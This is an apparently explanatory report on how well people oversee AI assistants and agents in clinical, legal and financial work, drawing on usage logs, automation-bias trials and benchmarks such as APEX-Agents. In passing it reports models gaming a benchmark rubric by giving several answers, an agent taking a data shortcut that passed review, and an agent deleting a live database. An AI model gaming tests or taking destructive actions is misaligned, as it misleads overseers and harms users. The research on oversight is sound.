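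Finding sources, drafting and giving advice each call for a different kind of checking. Someone who uses an assistant to find sources will often read them anyway. Someone who uses it to write a draft has to check every statement, and as the lawyer in *Farris* found, hours of editing can leave false quotations in place. Advice is harder still to check, because the recommendation may be wrong for a particular patient even if every source is accurate. A doctor can judge it only if she has examined the patient and formed her own view.

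Summaries don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A doctor who asks for a patient's history may think of it as a search, but Scout has to select which of several hundred notes matter, and that is a clinical judgement even if the doctor didn't ask for advice. Summaries are also Scout's most common output, so doctors may not recognise much of the advice they get from it.

Users can also ask a tool to do things outside its intended role. Duke says that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, yet 14.7% of its tasks fell into the category that includes risk assessments and recommendations. That category also includes simple calculations, so the logs do not show how many users wanted Scout to make a medical decision.

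These habits may not carry over to law and finance. Lawyers have more reason than researchers to check their citations, because their opponents may look them up, while analysts writing internal memos may have less. A provider's count of lawyers or analysts with accounts would not show whether they check sources, because even daily users may not read them.

### Asking an assistant for an agent's work

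None of these tools could send or file anything, so their logs cannot show them doing so. But users did request work that a person could submit with little further effort. Asta's users asked for complete sections of papers and filled-in tables, and one wanted a PhD proposal that could evade plagiarism software. Haddad and colleagues conclude that users expect Asta to work as a general-purpose agent.

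Some of these users had chosen the wrong tool. Paper Finder returns a list of papers whatever the user asks for, and the odds that a user clicked on any result were about half as high when the query asked for written content. Paper Finder was not designed to write, so a provider that wanted to satisfy these users would be tempted to add that function. OpenEvidence has already added paperwork tools to its medical search.

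Product names don't reliably show whether this has happened. Synduct calls DR. INFO "agentic", but the system only breaks a question into steps, searches and writes a cited answer. It cannot open a patient's record or prescribe, so it is an assistant by the definition in the first section.

A clinical note from Scout is much closer to an action than a list of papers is. About 14.5% of Scout's tasks were to write a clinical document or note, and another 0.8% were to write a message to a patient or someone else outside the hospital. A clinician still has to put the text into the record or send it. That step protects the patient if the clinician reads the text first, but if she copies it unread, there is little practical difference from an agent writing directly to the record.

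Users also delegate decisions by saving instructions for reuse. Duke's clinicians had used 752 saved tasks a total of 15,322 times, and about a quarter of those uses involved program-like instructions, such as rules that branch according to what Scout finds in the chart. A clinician who saves a rule doesn't have to explain it again for each patient, but if she gets a threshold wrong, Scout will apply it to every patient until someone notices.

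Duke's controls become stricter as more people use a saved task. A clinician may use her own task freely as long as she validates each output. Before a group of about 6 to 20 people can use it, someone has to evaluate at least 30 runs. Wider use needs approval from the health system, which only two of the 752 tasks had received. Thirty runs without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious errors is below about 10%, so users still need to check each output.

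## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Having a reviewer approve an AI agent's actions in advance protects a client only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Researchers measure how often reviewers do by planting errors or using questions with known answers, then counting how many wrong outputs people accept. They call accepting wrong outputs overreliance, or automation bias.

### How often people open the sources

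In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and the students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

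The study is weak evidence about professionals because its participants were twelve students asking why leaves change colour in the fall. Clicks are as rough a measure of checking here as in Asta's logs. The researchers planted no errors, so leaving a reference unopened did not necessarily lead to a mistake. But they had asked the students to judge accuracy, which is more encouragement to check than most users get.

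People may skip sources because opening them takes effort. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw an AI's verdicts on public claims and could reveal the evidence in the same window. They overwhelmingly rated the evidence the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when the AI also explained its verdict.

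### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested which material helps people find errors. They showed each of 162 members of the American public 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. One group of 54 could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

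| Material | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% | About 2% |

The last two columns follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong.

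People shown explanations caught about half as many errors as people shown paragraphs. The effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, was 1.78 for that comparison and 1.18 for explanations against the full article. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Explanations raised acceptance most for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal. A chart summary or legal memo is more like those answers than like an answer that is just a place name.

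Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people given explanations also rejected fewer right answers. This could mislead a firm choosing a checking tool. If only 2% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those given explanations would judge about 97% of answers correctly, compared with 84% for those given paragraphs, but the group given explanations would miss three times as many errors.

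The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, however. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. A model that checks neutrally might do better, as GPT-4.1 did when it flagged all six unsupported claims in Scout's outputs. The experiment identifies the danger of an explanation that argues for the answer but looks like an independent check.

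### Physicians given wrong advice

Professionals might be harder to mislead than members of the public. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

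Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, that gap was about 29 points in those cases.

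That gap combines two effects, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none. Some physicians may have followed a wrong recommendation, while others may have ignored it and gone without help. Wrong advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below their unaided level. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

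Reviewers may keep accepting an AI's errors even after repeated evidence that it makes them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each, with AI recommendations that were wrong in 11. Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, and they rejected 16% of the correct ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some participants probably accepted recommendations they doubted. The participants came from a paid online panel and had no real patients to protect, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

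### When the citation seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answers and citations of CORA, a grounded AI research assistant, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

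In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one citation supported it.

The citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already finds CORA's answer persuasive may be more willing to see support for it, and the numbers are small. Still, the result shows that source checking can miss a wrong diagnosis, because a dermatology textbook can support a statement about a disease that the patient does not have. The CSIRO experiment could not show this limit because its planted errors contradicted the article, so reading the right paragraph could reveal them.

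### Reviewers who caught most errors

Some reviewers do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations by pathologists. Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists identified most of a model's hallucinations and made fewer errors overall with its help. The share they identified could be overstated if it rests on their own reports, since they could not report hallucinations they missed.

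The pathologists' AI was wrong only about 2% of the time, so Bainbridge's argument about rare errors would predict poor vigilance. The pathologists may have done well partly because they have to examine the tissue anyway and can compare it with the AI's prediction. A reviewer who sees only the AI's account of a case has nothing to compare it with.

### How much professional training helps

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) repeated an experiment with physicians that they had earlier run on members of the public. In the first of two versions, 105 physicians treated 60 fictional patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were false. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

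The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" patients, although the correct figure for both was 50. The public had made the same kind of mistake. Because the physicians treated fewer of the "low" patients, they also saw fewer of them recover, so their own decisions seemed to confirm the AI's label.

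The disease was fictional, so medical knowledge could not help, but experience offers some protection when reviewers can use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

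The kind of error can matter as much as the reviewer's training. CSIRO's lay participants caught about 81% of errors when they had the relevant paragraphs, which contained the answer. Choudhury's clinicians caught half, but they had to judge a diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't show that lay people are better reviewers.

Lawyers are in a better position than those clinicians when they check a quotation, because they can see whether it appears in the court's judgment. It is harder to check an analyst's forecast or whether a legal argument is the best one available. Evidence from trials of doctors may therefore apply better to legal and financial judgement than to checking citations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies. The closest to legal and financial work is a field experiment with management consultants, some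 of whose tasks were beyond the AI's abilities. It measured the quality of their work and their reliance on the AI, but did not plant errors for them to find.

### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first and as a second opinion for clinicians making a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, but they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Recording a first answer does at least show when a reviewer has changed her mind, so a hospital could ask a colleague to check those cases.

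There is better evidence that showing reviewers the source passage helps them catch errors that contradict it. In the CSIRO experiment, participants took 28% less time per judgement with three paragraphs than with the full article, and were not significantly less accurate. But they rejected more right answers with the paragraphs, about one in six, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them.

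General warnings that AI can be wrong seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed effects, and in one study a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. For Scout, such a description might prompt doctors to recheck any total dose.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific warning in a 2026 trial. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average assessment of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95%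 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain, but the physicians may have transferred their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light rather than becoming more critical. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, which gives the physician another reason to accept the mistake.

The evidence here for slowing down approvals is only indirect. Participants with the full article took longer than those with paragraphs but apparently caught no more errors, so extra time does not help much if people spend it searching. A lawyer who has to wait ten seconds before clicking "approve" might likewise spend them on something other than checking. Requiring her to open the cited page, or to type the number of the account that will receive a payment, would direct the extra time to the part most likely to contain a serious error.

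### Measuring an organisation's own reviewers

A bank cannot learn from these experiments how many errors its own staff catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms find out from their approval logs and tests. The working draft, whose first author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, suggests four measures.

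| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Approvals take less time than reading the request would | A reviewer who waits without reading |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never change a proposal | Edits that leave false statements in place, as in *Farris* |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers almost never refuse | An agent that is nearly always right |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers approve many of them | Real errors that are harder to spot |

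The last measure works by occasionally giving reviewers a proposed action that is materially wrong. If a reviewer approves it, the software blocks it, so the mistake harms nobody. This is the only one of the four measures that tests detection directly.

A high acceptance rate alone does not prove overreliance. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* examined 499 assessments in which an AI contradicted a clinician's first diagnosis. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of them, and when they did, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate might have told them to overrule the AI more often, which would have made their diagnoses worse.

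Measuring a reviewer's detection rate with planted errors takes a long time. If she catches 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. But if the firm plants one error in every 200 actions and she reviews 100 actions a day, she will need about 40 working weeks to see 100 planted errors. Most firms would have to pool results across a team, which could hide one careless reviewer among several good ones.

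Hsu and colleagues' scale has a level for agents whose every material action a person approves. If the logs show that people accept almost everything by reflex, the firm must instead classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks and only asks for help, regardless of its settings. This would stop a firm from claiming credit for oversight that people do not exercise in practice. The draft proposes these measures but does not test them, so it does not establish that firms using them would catch more errors.

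### Better review, or no time for it

Defenders of human approval can argue that poor detection is a reason to redesign review rather than abandon it. The CSIRO experiment supports this argument, since people caught about 41% or 81% of similar errors depending on what the screen showed. In the cost model from the second section, doubling the detection rate halves how large a potential loss must be to justify the cost of a review.

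Some work leaves no time for even a well-designed review. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems, which approve or decline a payment within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part in the decision.

Reviewers can also run out of time in slower work. The Scout outputs that Duke examined contained about 37 claims each. At CSIRO's 33 seconds per judgement, checking every claim would take about 20 minutes, but clinicians needed less than 10 minutes to do the whole task without Scout. A doctor who knows the patient would check faster than a member of the public, and one passage may be enough to check several claims. Even so, checking every claim could easily take up all the time Scout saves.

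A hospital could respond by having doctors check only the claims that affect treatment, such as allergies and doses. A card company can't do this at the moment of payment, so it has to limit in advance what the system can do and make its mistakes reversible. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent with tested limits and a safe way to stop may be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive person. That argument is stronger for a declined card, which the customer can try again, than for a wire transfer to the wrong account.

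## How much autonomy deployed agents are given

People who use agents at work often decide for themselves whether to supervise them through approval, monitoring or review. Most of the evidence on what they choose comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

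Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them, rather than giving up supervision. This is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if nobody became more watchful, because users who turn approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action in advance and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The 9% interruption rate does not measure how many of the uninterrupted turns contained a mistake that someone should have stopped.

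The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

An agent can also hand control back by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation for an action. But an agent is unlikely to ask about a mistake it hasn't recognized. For example, the accounting firm's agent that matched the timber merchant's invoice to the wrong order would have had no reason to stop.

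### A million actions through other companies' products

Anthropic also drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models. Claude used each call's context to score its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and to judge whether a person was involved. Anthropic could not link the calls into complete jobs, and privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

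| Share of tool calls | What Claude judged | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | The safeguard may not involve a person |
| 73% | A person is involved in some way | Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none |
| 0.8% | The action is irreversible, such as emailing a customer | A job may take dozens of harmless calls before the one that matters |

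Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because its manual checks found that Claude's errors were mostly overestimates. Claude could also underestimate involvement, since a customer's staff may review the work later in a system Anthropic cannot see. Claude found a person involved in 87% of calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

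The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it can understate how many professional jobs include an irreversible action. If an agent makes 49 calls to research and draft each brief and one to file it, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with a brief filed and read by the other side. The percentages also do not show whether a person approved the irreversible calls in particular.

Only about 6% of the calls came from law, finance and health care. SME Pilot (2026), a business newsletter that summarised the study, gives finance and accounting's share as 4.0%, compared with 49.7% for software engineering. Deep News' *Vast "Agent Blue Ocean Market"* gives health care's share as 1% and law's as 0.9%. Because these shares are so small, the three fields have little effect on the sample's averages. The overall figure for human involvement could still have been 73% if nobody had supervised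 any agents in these fields, as long as people were involved in about 78% of the other calls.

The risk scores are also hard to interpret. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Someone whose savings the agent was trading might rate that risk differently. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

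Anthropic has an interest in the results, since it sells the agents and studied its own customers with its own model. It concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The usage data support the claim about speed better than the claim about safety, because they do not compare the harm done with and without approvals.

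### Who decides what

Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

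This division of labour suits software better than law. A customer rarely cares which file contains a function, as long as the program works. Choosing which authority to cite in a brief might count as execution, but it is a legal judgement that can decide the motion.

Sessions with users whom Claude rated as novices in the subject ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users it rated intermediate or higher. Experts also delegated more, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with five for novices. Knowledge of the task mattered rather than programming skill, so an experienced litigator might direct a legal agent well without knowing how it works. But success counted as verified only if there was evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. An agent's legal memo has no tests to pass, so verifying it would depend mainly on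 the user's opinion.

### Replacing the person with an automated check

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic has since announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would by default no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval returns. In October, Anthropic said it would make this the default in most of its apps on those plans. A high rate of automatic approval may therefore no longer show that people have chosen autonomy, because they may only have kept the default.

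Anthropic argues that manual approval had become a reflex. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that people are more willing to object to a plan than to one command in a long series. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Using both safeguards would have raised the share of commands stopped only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six that the automated check allowed.

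The testers, however, worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting a real database might be more careful. The planted command was also obviously dangerous, whereas a payment to the wrong merchant can look exactly like a correct one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

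Anthropic's products for other professions started with more human control. According to AI Central's *Claude Moves In*, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business, which Anthropic launched in May 2026, require a person's approval before anything sends, posts or pays. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Scales Legal AI as Lawyers Become Cowork's Top Users* quotes Anthropic as saying that lawyers were the most engaged knowledge workers on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Their engagement is only weak evidence of how much authority they give the agent, since a lawyer can use it all day for drafts and file everything herself. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports on 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, about half of which went to business operations and text-based work.

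### Ten steps at a time

Companies that build their own agents tend to keep them on short runs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main survey results cover only the 86 respondents who described a system that was explicitly in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

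In 68% of these deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Companies have a good reason to limit the number of steps, because errors compound. The agent in the earlier example, which gets 99% of its steps right, has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error and about a 60% chance of completing 50. The interviewed teams deliberately accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control.

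People were also the main method of evaluation for 74% of the systems. That figure doesn't measure how many agents needed approval before acting, because people can evaluate an agent's work afterward. A bank, for example, could have its staff grade a sample of an agent's answers every week and still let it answer customers by itself. According to the interviews, most teams whose agents served outside customers used them to assist experts, who verified the final output. Many teams began with internal users, because mistakes there did less harm and a colleague was more likely to notice them.

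Of the 69 deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, 44% served finance and banking, whereas finance accounted for only 4.0% of tool calls in Anthropic's data. Both figures can be right because Pan and colleagues counted systems and let respondents name several fields, while Anthropic counted individual calls, which programming agents make in large numbers. A system that summarises reports for bank employees would count as finance, so the 44% share does not mean that the agents moved money.

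One of the 20 case studies covered health care agents that prepared and obtained insurance approvals, a task that takes up clinicians' time. A mistake could delay a patient's treatment but would not directly give the patient the wrong drug. Such work suited an agent partly because nobody needed an instant answer. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which also leaves time for a person to check.

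The study probably overstates how carefully companies supervise their agents. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, and a company with a badly supervised agent has little reason to discuss it with academics. The survey also closed in October 2025, so some of these companies may now let their agents run longer.

### What developers accept and what they do

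Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI in their work and where they did not. The researchers emailed 8,000 people, received 1,193 responses and kept 448 after removing those that were incomplete, careless or lacked substantive written answers. They sorted the answers into five levels by who decides and who acts.

Two boundaries on this scale matter most. At the first, the AI goes from making suggestions to producing work that takes effect only if the developer approves it. At the second, the AI goes ahead unless the developer stops it. Most developers accepted AI that produced work under their oversight, but they were often unwilling to let it go ahead without their approval.

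Developers were less willing to let AI act on tasks they felt accountable for. If lawyers and doctors feel the same way, their personal liability will limit what some agents are allowed to do, even if no rule requires approval. But developers were more willing to give up decisions when a task was mentally demanding, and in law the most demanding decisions are often the ones a client is paying a lawyer to make.

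These are preferences about the next one to three years, not observed behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who already used agents, autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. If a law firm lets each lawyer choose her own settings, an agent's autonomy might therefore depend more on who is using it than on the stakes of the case.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, more often approved agents' actions without close review. The survey data cannot establish why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests. When asked what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, developers cited firmer limits, visible actions or reversible effects in over half of their answers.

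Interviews give a better idea of what supervision involves from hour to hour. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four forms of oversight work.

| Form of oversight | When it happens | What a lawyer might do |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before she gives the agent a task | Withhold the court login |
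| Co-planning | Before the agent carries out its plan | Settle which arguments the brief will make |
| Real-time monitoring | During the run | Notice that the agent is searching the wrong state's law |
| Post hoc review | After the run | Read the brief and the cited cases |

Half of this work takes place before the agent acts, so counting approvals and interruptions misses much of the supervision. A developer who gives her agent only a copy of a database may sensibly approve every command that follows. But the developers in the study aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Many found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, even though code can pass every test and still fail in a part that nobody tested.

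### Right numbers, wrong method

Passi and Singh saw the same problem in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used the data from one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first marked it as correct.

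They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result with another fly or another group. A professional who checks only an agent's conclusion runs the same risk, for example if the agent values a company correctly only because two errors cancel out.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as a fly walks. If they did not, he knew at once that something was wrong. But the plot could not reveal every mistake. Some programming languages start counting at zero and others at one, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

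Accountants use similar quick checks, such as whether the books match the bank statement. If an agent pays $40,000 to the wrong merchant and records the payment, the books will still match the statement. A good check has to test the part of the work most likely to be wrong, and finding that part takes expertise.

Such knowledge is one of Passi and Singh's four conditions for effective oversight, along with observation, control and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, but in the systems Passi and Singh observed, companies focused on intervention and sometimes on control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

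A user without these conditions may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Passi and Singh apply the idea to agents whose makers describe the user as always in control.

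Elish's idea does not apply to their laboratory, because the scientists were looking for failures rather than being held responsible for them. It also does not excuse everyone who supervises an AI system. Steven Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, could have checked his quotations. An employee who has 12 seconds to approve each payment, and sees only a familiar supplier's name and an amount, fits the idea much more closely. Firing her after a loss would give the firm someone to blame, but her replacement would approve the same payment.

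### From a code change to a brief or a prescription

Programmers can let an agent run partly because they have unusually good ways to find and undo its mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not apply in fields where checking work takes as much expertise as producing it, and says trust could develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance.

| | Code change | Filed brief | Prescription |
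|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by software | Can run the program and its tests | Can find a false quotation, but not reliably the best argument | Can compare a drug with the patient's record, but not with facts missing from it |
| Trial before release | Can run on a copy | A colleague can argue against the draft | A doctor can review it, but nobody can try it on a copy of the patient |
| Correction afterwards | Can often restore the old version | Can file a correction after others have read the original | Can cancel it before the patient takes the drug |

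Mistakes in software are not always easy to undo. The Replit agent deleted a live database, and if code leaks customers' data, restoring an earlier version does not reverse the harm. But much professional work resembles ordinary programming until its last step. A lawyer can discard a bad draft as easily as a programmer can discard bad code, so she could reasonably let an agent research and write for an hour, as long as it cannot send anything outside the firm.

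The findings about people's attention probably carry over best. A lawyer or pharmacist who receives dozens of similar requests could also start approving them by habit, although personal liability might slow the decline in attention. The finding that experienced users approve less and interrupt more is a poor guide to overseeing the final step. Interrupting helps a programmer because she can usually repair what the agent has just done, whereas a lawyer who interrupts after the agent has filed a document is too late to stop the filing.

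Sometimes a firm can make an agent's last step easier to undo, as it is in software, by delaying when it takes effect. If an agent's prescription waits at the pharmacy for two hours, a doctor who notices a mistake can still cancel it, and the wait matters little to a patient who has a week's supply left. The same delay could harm a patient who needs an antibiotic immediately, and a legal brief due at midnight cannot wait until morning.

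## Tests of agents doing professional tasks alone and with people

Usage data show how much freedom people give agents, but rarely whether the agents' work was good. To measure quality, researchers give agents professional tasks and compare the results with a correct answer or a professional's work. A few studies also test what happens when a person shares or reviews the work.

### How a banking task becomes a test

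*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Mercor, the company that created the test, recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. Teams of these professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, with one person playing the client. Each project produced an average of 166 files, such as emails, spreadsheets and slides. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete with those files and ordinary office software.

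In one task, an agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the company Kenvue (KVUE), which means dividing its share price by its earnings per share. The agent must use the share price implied by the bank's valuation model, not the market price, and take the earnings from the annual accounts of a particular date. The arithmetic is simple, but an agent that opens the wrong accounts will produce a wrong ratio that looks reasonable.

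Experts write a rubric for each task, with about four criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. The agent passes only if it meets them all. Another model marks the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of a sample of 747 marks. Other professionals did 96 of the tasks from scratch to check whether they were fair, which exposed minor problems in 10% of those.

The standard is strict, but the test leaves out much of the job. The agent cannot ask anyone for clarification, 422 of the 480 tasks end in a message rather than a file, and no work reaches a real client. A high score is good evidence that an agent can find information and do calculations, but not that it knows when to ask someone before sending the results.

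### The newest scores

When the test appeared in January 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 5 later reached 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*.

In July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The rubric checked whether the right answer was present, so a model that valued a company using both the mean and the median would pass if either was right. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. It is a nuisance when an assistant's user can choose between the answers, but an agent making a payment has to settle on one amount.

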